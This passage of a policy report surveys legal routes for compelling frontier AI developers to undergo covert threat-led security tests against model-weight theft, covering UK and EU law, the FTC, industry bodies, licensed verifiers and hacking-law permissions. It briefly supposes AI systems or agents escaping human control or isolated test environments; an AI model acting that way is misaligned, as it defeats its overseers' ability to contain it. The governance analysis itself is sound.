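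On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with the details left to later regulations and consultation with industry. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would go much further, giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

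These accounts are compatible, because a minister can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. If the final Act allows the government to test a company's platforms, it could provide a legal basis for threat-led tests. Yet the ministers who proposed it were worried mainly about what AI might do to others. In October the Cabinet Office said the aim was to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including systems that escape human control. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were separately considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A regulator relying on these provisions to attack a developer's network should expect a challenge unless the later regulations expressly mention model theft.

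Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on foreign models, and more regulation could delay them. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. A threat-led test need not add to those delays, though a developer might still release a model late in Britain if doing so kept it outside the law. Smith also complains that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, a criticism that applies more strongly to a law that would let officials attack private networks than to a reporting rule.

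Others think the Bill does too little. Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that a House of Lords committee had urged the government to widen the scope of cyber security regulation and make sure that regulators have the resources to enforce it. By then the Bill had been in development for more than five years. Gowling WLG, in *Regulating data centres*, expects the Bill's duties to start only after further regulations and codes of practice.

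### The EU's NIS2 Directive

The EU's main law on infrastructure security is the NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through their own legislation. It covers cloud providers, data centre services and many other sectors but does not list AI developers. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) includes the directive among the laws that may apply to AI agents, depending on what an agent does, where it operates and who uses it.

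A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might qualify as a cloud provider. The definition includes remote access to a large, flexible pool of shared computing, and software delivered online can meet it. If OpenAI or Anthropic qualified, the Irish authorities would probably be responsible, because both companies have European offices in Dublin. The rules on data centres would not cover a developer's private training cluster. They apply to companies that provide data centre services to others, and the directive's recitals exclude a data centre that a company owns and runs for its own purposes.

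National authorities can inspect the most important companies, order security audits, scan their systems for weaknesses and demand evidence. They can also order a company to carry out an audit's recommendations by a deadline. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power to enforce an audit's recommendations would be valuable after a threat-led test, and DORA's lead overseer lacks it. But the directive does not mention covert attacks, and an authority that treated the word "audit" as permission to deceive a developer's staff would meet the same legal objections as the AI Office.

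To add AI developers to NIS2, the EU would have to amend the directive, and member states would then have to change their own laws. A single country could act sooner, because NIS2 sets only minimum requirements. Ireland, for example, could pass a law requiring tests of developers based there, though it might hesitate because companies could avoid the tests by moving to another member state.

### What the FTC can order after a case

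The FTC could reach an AI developer whether or not the developer serves a bank or a power company. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in a 2015 case involving the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that poor data security could count as unfair.

Most such cases end in a settlement with a binding order. A typical order requires the company to run a detailed security programme, carry out yearly penetration tests and hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor and receives the first assessment. If the company violates the order, the FTC can ask a court to impose a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing violation may count separately, which would add up to about $18 million a year, and the FTC can often allege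 many violations at once.

An FTC order could require threat-led tests, but it would have to describe them precisely. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant. The FTC could specify a covert attack every three years, list the systems to include and set deadlines for repairs. The company's lawyers would negotiate the wording, and an ordinary FTC assessor could not check whether the testers had convincingly imitated a foreign state.

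The FTC would first need a case against a developer. Most of its security cases involve stolen customer data, where the injury to consumers is easy to explain. Theft of model weights might not expose any customer's data, and the people at risk would be those whom someone later attacked with the stolen model, who may have no connection to the developer. To call weak protection "unfair", the FTC would have to show that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Deception might be easier to prove if a developer's published account of its defences were false. California's requirement that developers describe how they protect their weights will give the FTC more accounts of this kind to check.

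The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

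The FTC's investigation does not mean that the companies broke the law, and it had not produced an order by early December, but it could still lead to one that covers network security. If an AI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated system, the same weak isolation might help an intruder get in, so the FTC could reasonably ask for tests of both problems.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, the FTC used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about companion chatbots. It could ask every frontier developer when outside testers last attacked its systems, how far they got and what the company fixed afterward. The FTC would need approval from the White House budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are fewer frontier developers than that.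 It could not use section 6(b) to order a new test.

### Speed, coverage and expertise

The Bank of England has the most relevant experience, and the critical third parties regime has become faster to use. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the first designations took three years, but the second group followed within about four months. The FTC can be much slower. Marriott disclosed the theft of guests' records in November 2018, and the FTC completed its order in December 2024. Six years would be too long to wait after a theft of model weights, because the stolen model would be obsolete before the first test.

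| Route | Speed | Coverage | Expertise in attack tests | Smallest legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Months to designate | Systemic services to finance | High, from CBEST | Add theft of a supplier's model to the grounds for designation and testing |
| DORA | Immediate through bank contracts; about a year by designation | Services to EU financial firms | High among national authorities | Let the lead overseer order tests and repairs, including of systems that store weights |
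| Bank Service Company Act | Immediate for covered services | Work done for US banks | Low for compulsory covert tests | Name AI services and authorise threat-led tests of the whole supplier |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Probably years, after further regulations | Data centres and critical suppliers; possibly developers | Moderate, from TBEST | Add frontier developers by regulation, with an express power to order covert tests |
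| NIS2 | Years for an EU amendment | Perhaps developers that count as cloud providers | Varies by country | Add frontier developers to the listed sectors and permit covert tests |
| FTC | Often years for each case | Companies under an order | Low; it relies on outside assessors | Let it set security rules for developers without a prior case |

The change to the critical third parties regime, though it looks small, would alter the regime's purpose. The Treasury would be asking financial regulators to protect the public from a stolen model, and they might fairly reply that they had neither the staff nor the mandate. They could do well at the narrower job of testing the AI services that banks use and telling another authority about any sign that testers could reach the model weights. The law restricts what financial regulators may do with confidential information, so Parliament would have to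 make sure they could legally share these findings.

For Britain, regulations under the new Bill would be the better way to cover model weights, if the final Act lets ministers create a testing power as clear as Ofcom's over telecoms companies. Ministers would not need a separate AI law, and they could put the duty directly on the developer. They would have to write the regulations carefully for companies abroad and pay for the regulator's extra work. Ofcom made a slow start with its telecoms powers, so testing might not begin soon after the regulations pass.

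The United States has no comparable bill to extend. Congress could give the FTC power to make security rules for frontier developers, as it has for non-bank financial companies. The FTC's rule for those companies requires either continuous monitoring or a yearly penetration test. A similar rule for AI could require a threat-led test, with another agency approving the threat intelligence and observing the test. The FTC could then act before any weights were stolen, without having to prove that weak protection had injured a consumer.

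## Industry bodies and licensed private auditors

Private bodies could do some of a testing authority's work in three ways. Developers could join an association that tests its members. Congress could give a self-regulatory body the power to make rules and impose fines under a public regulator's oversight. Or the government could license competing private auditors and require each developer to hire one.

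Any of these bodies could pay experts more than most public agencies can, but none can currently make a frontier developer take a threat-led test. The two main American plans for outside auditors, a bill in Congress and a White House accord, do not require one either.

### An association that tests its members

The leading developers' main association is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Its executive director, Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that members have a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities, and that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Members could also use this channel to share lessons from tests. But the channel rests on a voluntary agreement,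 and Meserole described no power for the Forum to attack a member's network, demand its test reports or order repairs.

The members could create such powers by contract. Each could agree to be tested every three years by a team the Forum's staff chose, show the staff the full results, and either fix serious weaknesses or leave the Forum. A company that left would lose access to the shared information and some of its reputation, but that might harm it less than delaying a new model to make repairs. The contract would not bind xAI, which is not a member.

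American nuclear operators have made a similar arrangement work, backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted the institute's criticism for years. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that reactor operators had slept on duty, and the institute's criticism then helped to force out the company's leaders.

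Nuclear operators also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a weaker reason to police one another, because a theft from one company might help its rivals.

Mitch and colleagues propose a more formal body, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules. A developer would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit. If a committee approved the results, the developer would appear in a public registry of certified companies. If a company fell short, the organisation could require it to follow a corrective plan, suspend or withdraw its certificate, and publicise the failure.

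RAND rates this plan medium-low both for the security it would achieve and for likely compliance, since strict standards would discourage companies from joining. It is the least burdensome of RAND's three compliance schemes, and developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them than if the rules came from a government. RAND lists vulnerability scans, incident reports and periodic audits as checks. Members would have to agree among themselves to add threat-led tests.

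### How contracts enforce the payment card rules

A private rule can be effective if a company that breaks it loses something it cannot operate without. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which protects card numbers, is the only purely industry-led scheme that Mitch and colleagues studied, and their comparison lists no statute supporting it.

In 2006, five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that writes the standard. The council does not fine anyone. The card companies have contracts with the banks that process shops' payments, and those banks have contracts with the shops. After a breach, a card company can charge the bank, which passes the charge on to the shop. In 2013 the shoe retailer Genesco sued Visa over more than $13 million that Visa had collected from the retailer's banks in this way. A shop that persistently refuses to comply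 can lose the ability to take cards.

Government has only a supporting role. Courts enforce the contracts, and Nevada law requires businesses that accept cards to follow the standard, but the scheme worked for years before the Nevada law.

The standard requires many businesses to have a penetration test at least once a year, although they may use their own qualified staff. The checks have not always been reliable. Mitch and colleagues cite research in which some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The retailer Target passed its payment card assessment in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards.

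Most AI developers depend on a few suppliers for chips and cloud computing, much as merchants depend on card companies. A cloud company could make threat-led tests a condition of renting out a large training cluster. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the obvious candidates, but they also develop models, so a rival that lost its computing over a disputed test would accuse them of using security as a pretext for hurting a competitor.

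Large customers would be more neutral. A bank or hospital group could refuse to buy from a developer that had not taken a test, and could write this condition into its own contract without consulting anyone. One customer might have little influence over a developer with thousands of others, but a government or a very large bank might have enough.

### How NERC and FINRA obtained their powers

The electricity industry relied on voluntary rules for decades. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry created what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC had no legal power to enforce its standards, and some companies did not fully follow them, as Mitch and colleagues recount. NERC asked Congress for help. After an even larger blackout in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act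 of 2005.

That law added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. It allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one body to write reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC. NERC drafts each standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a neglected subject. An approved standard binds every company that owns, operates or uses the main grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC.

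NERC can fine a company after giving it notice and a hearing. It must then file the penalty with FERC, which has at least 30 days to review it before it takes effect. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a utility that it did not name for 127 violations of NERC's security standards.

NERC's cybersecurity standards have legal force, but a government review cited by Mitch and colleagues found gaps between the standards and recognised best practice. NERC requires an active vulnerability assessment of the most important control systems about every three years, but companies may carry it out in a test environment rather than on live systems.

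The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does a similar job for more than 3,000 US securities firms, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, fine them and expel them. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can change them, and it can reduce or cancel a penalty on appeal. An AI body built on this model could require threat-led tests without each developer's consent, through a rule approved by its public regulator.

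FINRA doesn't depend much on any single member. If an AI body had only six members, each would on average provide a sixth of its income, and the members' employees would know more about the technology than most of the body's staff. A member could do real damage by threatening to stop paying. Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the grid companies while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors. A law for AI developers should go further by giving outsiders a majority on the board and making members' fees compulsory.

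### Limits on giving public power to a private body

The US Constitution limits the power Congress can give to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Congress then passed a new law under which local industry boards proposed coal prices and a government commission decided whether to accept them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Under these cases, a private body may help to regulate an industry if a public agency supervises it and has the final say.

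Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how early a government agency must review a private regulator's decisions. In November 2024, one court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Another ruled that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much freedom to investigate and punish people, even though the FTC could review its penalties afterwards. Other appeals courts upheld the same law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the horse-racing cases back for reconsideration.

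A private AI body that attacked a developer's network on its own authority would invite a similar challenge. A safer arrangement would have the public regulator sign each test order and approve any order to suspend training before it took effect. The regulator would still need skilled test managers, so delegation would save the government less work than it might hope.

Parliament has more freedom. The UK's Takeover Panel, a body drawn largely from the financial industry, enforced its rules on company takeovers for almost four decades before it received statutory powers in 2006. It succeeded partly because firms in the City of London depended on one another's goodwill. A panel of AI developers, most of them in California, could not count on the same mutual dependence.

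### The antitrust risk

Competitors who agree on security rules may also break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

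The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, because executives may lawfully express similar opinions in public. A plaintiff challenging a joint testing scheme would not have this problem, since the companies would have signed a contract. The dispute would be about whether the scheme harmed competition more than it helped.

Courts usually accept that safety standards can be useful, but they look closely at who applies them. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people connected with one manufacturer used the society's safety committee to discredit a competitor's product. The same could happen if one developer's staff sat on a committee that withdrew a rival's security certificate a week before a major release, and the decision would look suspicious even if it were correct.

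Members could reduce the risk by leaving all decisions to independent staff and by not sharing test findings, prices or release dates with one another. A 2004 federal law limits the damages a standards organisation may have to pay if the organisation notifies the government of its work, but the law does not protect the companies that take part. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a proposed scheme, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

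Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust law. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked also wanted guidance but opposed a formal exemption. A body like FINRA would face less antitrust risk than a purely voluntary one, because courts have sometimes protected conduct from such claims when the SEC actively supervised it.

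### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Under a licensing law, each developer would deal with its own auditor and would not need its competitors' agreement. The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The text of 22 July leaves the bill number and committee blank, and Congress is not known to have passed the bill by early December. The bill reworks part of the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft that would also have given CAISI a founding statute.

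Both texts call the private auditors "independent verification organizations".

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which frontier developers must hire one | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
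| What the verifier does | Checks compliance and judges whether risk controls are adequate | Judges whether risk controls are adequate; another auditor checks compliance |
| How often it reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The new thresholds would leave out some companies worth testing. A developer must exceed both to be covered, so a company with revenue of $4 billion over three years could avoid hiring a verifier even if it had spent $30 billion on AI. It would still need a yearly compliance audit, but the auditor would not need a licence and would mainly check whether the company had followed its own published framework.

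The bill requires the developer to "retain" a verifier and has no clause on who pays, though presumably the developer would. It expressly allows a developer to pay its compliance auditor, provided the fee does not depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. It leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from.

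Security is part of the verifier's job, but the bill does not require an attack test. Each large developer's framework must explain how the developer protects unpublished weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The July text also widened the definition of catastrophic risk to include risks from how a developer stores a model, which gives a verifier a better reason to examine theft. The verifier may ask for access to records, staff and systems, and may subcontract work to specialists, who could include professional testers. But, as under the EU's AI Act, it gets this access on request rather than covertly.

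The Under Secretary might try to require threat-led tests by regulation, since the bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for verifiers' assessments. A rule could require every framework to include a covert test every three years, and a developer that did not comply with its framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Developers could object, as they could to a similar rule in New York, so an express clause in the bill would be much safer.

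The power to order an extra assessment at any time has a similar limit. The Under Secretary could use it to recheck findings, see whether a developer had made recommended changes, or follow a significant change in risk. None of these purposes clearly covers a covert attack.

The bill is stronger on reporting problems than on fixing them. The verifier must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has a week to judge whether that is enough. The developer must pass this opinion to the Under Secretary. It can face a penalty if it fails to report, but the verification section has no penalty for declining to make the recommended repairs.

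If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use until the company put specified security measures in place. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on that ground. A later law that gave a testing authority the power to suspend training because of an imminent danger would have to refer expressly to this section of the bill.

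The bill would also indefinitely bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. The ban would probably cover a state law on threat-led tests.

Verifiers would have some reason to be candid. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it assessed fail to control catastrophic risk adequately. The July bill adds an exception, absent from the June draft, for a verifier that reported the problem and was ignored, so a verifier could protect its licence by reporting problems in writing. Both texts also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

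### What the White House accord promises

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of control:

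- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. An auditor checking whether an AI agent could escape a test environment might notice a weakness that an intruder could use to get in. But a company could keep all four promises without anyone testing whether a foreign spy could copy its weights.

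The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had since agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim for the board committee to meet by then. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire a firm in December and receive its first report years later.

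The companies agreed the dates with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) listed the FTC chairman as its other head. By December, Clayton was chair and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson were vice chairs. The task force had adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

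Clayton and the FTC would be useful together on a testing authority. As an intelligence chief, Clayton could arrange for testers to receive intelligence on foreign hackers, and the FTC could investigate companies that misled their customers. But, as with the June executive order, only Congress could give them the power to require a test.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory duty, so officials cannot fine a company for missing the December deadline, choosing a friendly auditor or ignoring the auditor's findings. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its systems, the FTC could perhaps pursue it for deception. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that admitted it had changed its mind. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

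### When the company picks and pays the tester

A company that chooses its own examiner can reward a lenient one with more work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment on this problem with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

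Threat-led tests are harder to check than pollution audits, because nobody can repeat a covert attack on defences that the company has since repaired, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Unlike pollution auditors, testers also have a professional reason to find weaknesses, since a firm that never breaks in will struggle to win clients. A developer is therefore more likely to influence the scope, the length of the attack or the wording of the report than to persuade testers to fabricate a pass.

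Other work for the same client makes the conflict of interest worse, as Wackenhut's contracts to guard nuclear plants could have done. Suppose a security firm earns $3 million for testing a developer once every three years and $4 million a year for helping to defend it. Over three years the defensive work brings in $12 million, four times as much as the test, and the firm could lose both contracts if its report embarrassed the developer.

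US law dealt with a similar problem in accounting. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same clients. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. The White House accord has a similar board committee and outside auditor, but it has no public body to inspect the auditor and no ban on other business between the auditor and the company it audits.

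Banks also pay for their own threat-led tests, but the authorities restrict which testers they can hire, monitor the attack and can see the findings. A bank therefore gains much less from choosing a weak tester. The FRONTIER Act would provide for licensed verifiers and prompt access to reports, but the Under Secretary would not approve each developer's choice of verifier or watch the work in progress.

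Competition among verifiers could make them cheaper and more skilled, but it could also let a developer choose the most accommodating one. Verifiers would have perhaps half a dozen very large developers as customers, so one that lost a customer might lose a large part of its income. The bill would have the GAO report every year on whether enough verifiers existed and whether they were independent of the industry. These reports could reveal a problem in the market, but they would come too late to correct a particular test.

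### The clauses each form would need

An association could write its clauses into a contract among its members, while a self-regulatory body or a licensing scheme would need a statute.

| Subject | Membership contract | Statute for a self-regulatory body | Statute for licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be tested | Each member promises a test at fixed intervals | Every developer above a threshold must join and take tests | Add a threat-led test to the verifier's duties |
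| Scope and intelligence | Independent staff approve both | The body proposes both and the public regulator approves them | A public test manager approves both |
| Choice of tester | The association's staff choose | The body assigns testers, with a ban on recent defensive work | The regulator assigns the tester or can veto the company's choice |
| Payment | Members pay into a common fund | A compulsory levy | A fixed fee, paid through the regulator |
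| Secrecy | Members' employees never see rivals' test dates or findings | A legal duty of secrecy, with closed appeals | Permission for covert access, beyond access on request |
| Results | A contractual right to every significant finding | The body and the regulator receive them together | The regulator and the developer receive them together |
| Repair | Deadlines, backed by a deposit | Orders and fines, with public approval before any suspension of training | The regulator can order a repair because of a finding |
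| Lessons | Share them through independent staff, without company names | Publish combined findings and send details securely to members | Require verifiers to report common weaknesses to the regulator |
| Antitrust | Guidance from the Justice Department | Express protection for rules that the regulator has approved | No joint decisions among developers |

A deposit would give a membership contract some of the force it otherwise lacks. A developer might place $500 million with a neutral bank and lose part of it for each month a serious repair was late. The members would have to justify the amount as compensation for the harm delay could cause, because American courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that merely punish.

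The six companies that signed the accord could start threat-led testing without waiting for Congress. They are already negotiating with auditors, and each could add a covert test to its contract, bar the tester from doing defensive work for the company, and tell the auditor to send the full findings to CAISI. The task force could ask for these terms when the companies set their minimum standards in January. A company could still cancel the contract before the testers began.

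## Legal permissions and a worked example of shared authority

A developer that agrees to a threat-led test still has to make sure the attack is legal. Breaking into a computer is a crime in the United States and Britain unless the right person has permitted it, and a developer does not own every machine and building that a realistic attacker would use. Whichever body runs the tests will also need people cleared to read secret intelligence, protection for the reports, and rules about who pays for accidents. If the developer operates in several countries, the governments of those countries will have to agree on who is in charge.

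### Permission to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects US commerce. A first offence normally carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the offender acted for financial gain. Paid testers who copied model weights without valid permission would meet both conditions. Causing damage without permission is a separate offence, and crashing a server counts as damage.

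The Act exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies and US intelligence agencies. The NSA could rely on this if another law authorised its test. CAISI and CISA probably could not, because neither is a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Testers hired by a company need permission from whoever controls the computer, unless Congress passes a law authorising the attack. Such a law should also override state hacking laws, which apply separately.

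The UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is more precise about whose permission counts. A tester needs consent from someone entitled to control access to the program or data. If an act might impair a computer, consent must come from someone who is responsible for that computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. Testers commit an offence under these provisions only if they know they lack permission, so an honest mistake about a consent letter would be a defence. The Bank of England does not let a CBEST test move past procurement until the firm confirms its contracts are in place, and it expects the testers to have permission for every system in scope.

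Parliament could also give the permission itself. Section 10 of the Computer Misuse Act protects conduct that another "enactment" authorises or requires, and that word covers regulations as well as Acts. A British testing law could therefore protect testers even if the system's owner refused. But the definition includes only UK legislation, so an order from a US regulator would not protect someone who attacked a server in London.

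The British government's planned reform of the Act would not help much. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported the plan in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relied on people briefed on the proposals, described a defence that would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, but threat-led testers need to use the weakness to go further. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, could use the defence, and they would have to do the work personally. The government had not said whether an AI agent's work could qualify.

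American researchers have a little more protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. State AI laws are unlikely to protect researchers from either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of the ten bills it examined had a safe harbour for security research done with AI.

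### What a developer cannot consent to

In September 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from the security firm Coalfire to try to break into courthouses. The sheriff of Dallas County arrested them inside one, although they carried a letter from their client. The county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later.

AI developers could easily cause the same problem, because they rent much of their computing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without asking. It forbids them to test AWS infrastructure outside those accounts, or the AWS services themselves. AWS allows no customer penetration tests for at least one service, Connect Customer.

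These limits are reasonable, since other customers depend on the same infrastructure. But a foreign intelligence service might well try to reach a developer's weights through an employee of the cloud company. The developer cannot permit testers to do that, so it would have to negotiate permission with each supplier. A law could instead require any company that stores a frontier model's weights to accept tests of the systems that protect them. Both the UK and EU financial schemes allow a supplier's staff to join the control team, so somebody at the cloud company could help to keep the simulated attack safe without telling the company's defenders about it.

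A developer also cannot give permission to break into its employees' homes, phones or personal email accounts, though a spy might start with any of these. Testers can instead be given a leg-up, such as the kind of password a spy could have found on an engineer's phone.

### Clearances for secret intelligence

To read classified US intelligence, a person generally needs a favourable background investigation, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know the material. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, which would exclude many AI researchers and security engineers. A testing firm that keeps classified files also needs a clearance as a company, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the firm for it.

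Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers wider access to government vetting of staff. This would help a control team, but clearing everyone involved in a test could take many months. If the testers worked from a declassified tearline, only the authority's test manager and an alternate would need to read the original intelligence, so the authority could manage with very few cleared people.

International tests are harder to arrange. The United States bars all foreign nationals from seeing some of its intelligence, so a British test manager could not read it even with the highest British clearance. Britain also needs American permission before it passes US intelligence to anyone else. The agencies would have to decide early which version of the intelligence each government's officials could see. EU authorities already consider such limits when they approve testers for banks, because the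 European Commission lets them reject a firm that does not meet national security law.

### Keeping the reports out of court

A report on how testers reached a company's weights would be useful to thieves, journalists and anyone suing the company. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, which would probably include such a report, but an agency might have to defend that view in court. Another exemption covers examination reports by financial regulators, and an AI authority would need a similar one.

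Existing protection for information about critical infrastructure is a poor substitute. Since 2002, federal law has shielded infrastructure security information that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security, but it would not shield a report that the department compelled a company to submit.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act has an absolute exemption for information that another law forbids a public body to disclose. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act forbids regulators to disclose much of what banks tell them, so that information is exempt. Parliament could copy the section into a law on security testing of AI developers.

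Lawsuits are a bigger worry for a developer. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers who were suing over a data breach. The bank said it had commissioned the report because of the litigation, but the court found the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. A developer that was legally required to take a test would have an even weaker argument for withholding the report, so it might press the testers to write as little as possible.

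Congress could limit the use of test reports in lawsuits, as it has for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports. People suing for damages over a plane crash cannot use the Board's report as evidence, although they can prove the same facts in other ways. But someone harmed by a stolen model would have good reason to want the test report, especially if it showed that the developer had known about the weakness and done nothing. The protection could therefore end if the developer missed its deadline for fixing the weakness, which would also give it a reason to finish on time.

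### Who pays for an accident

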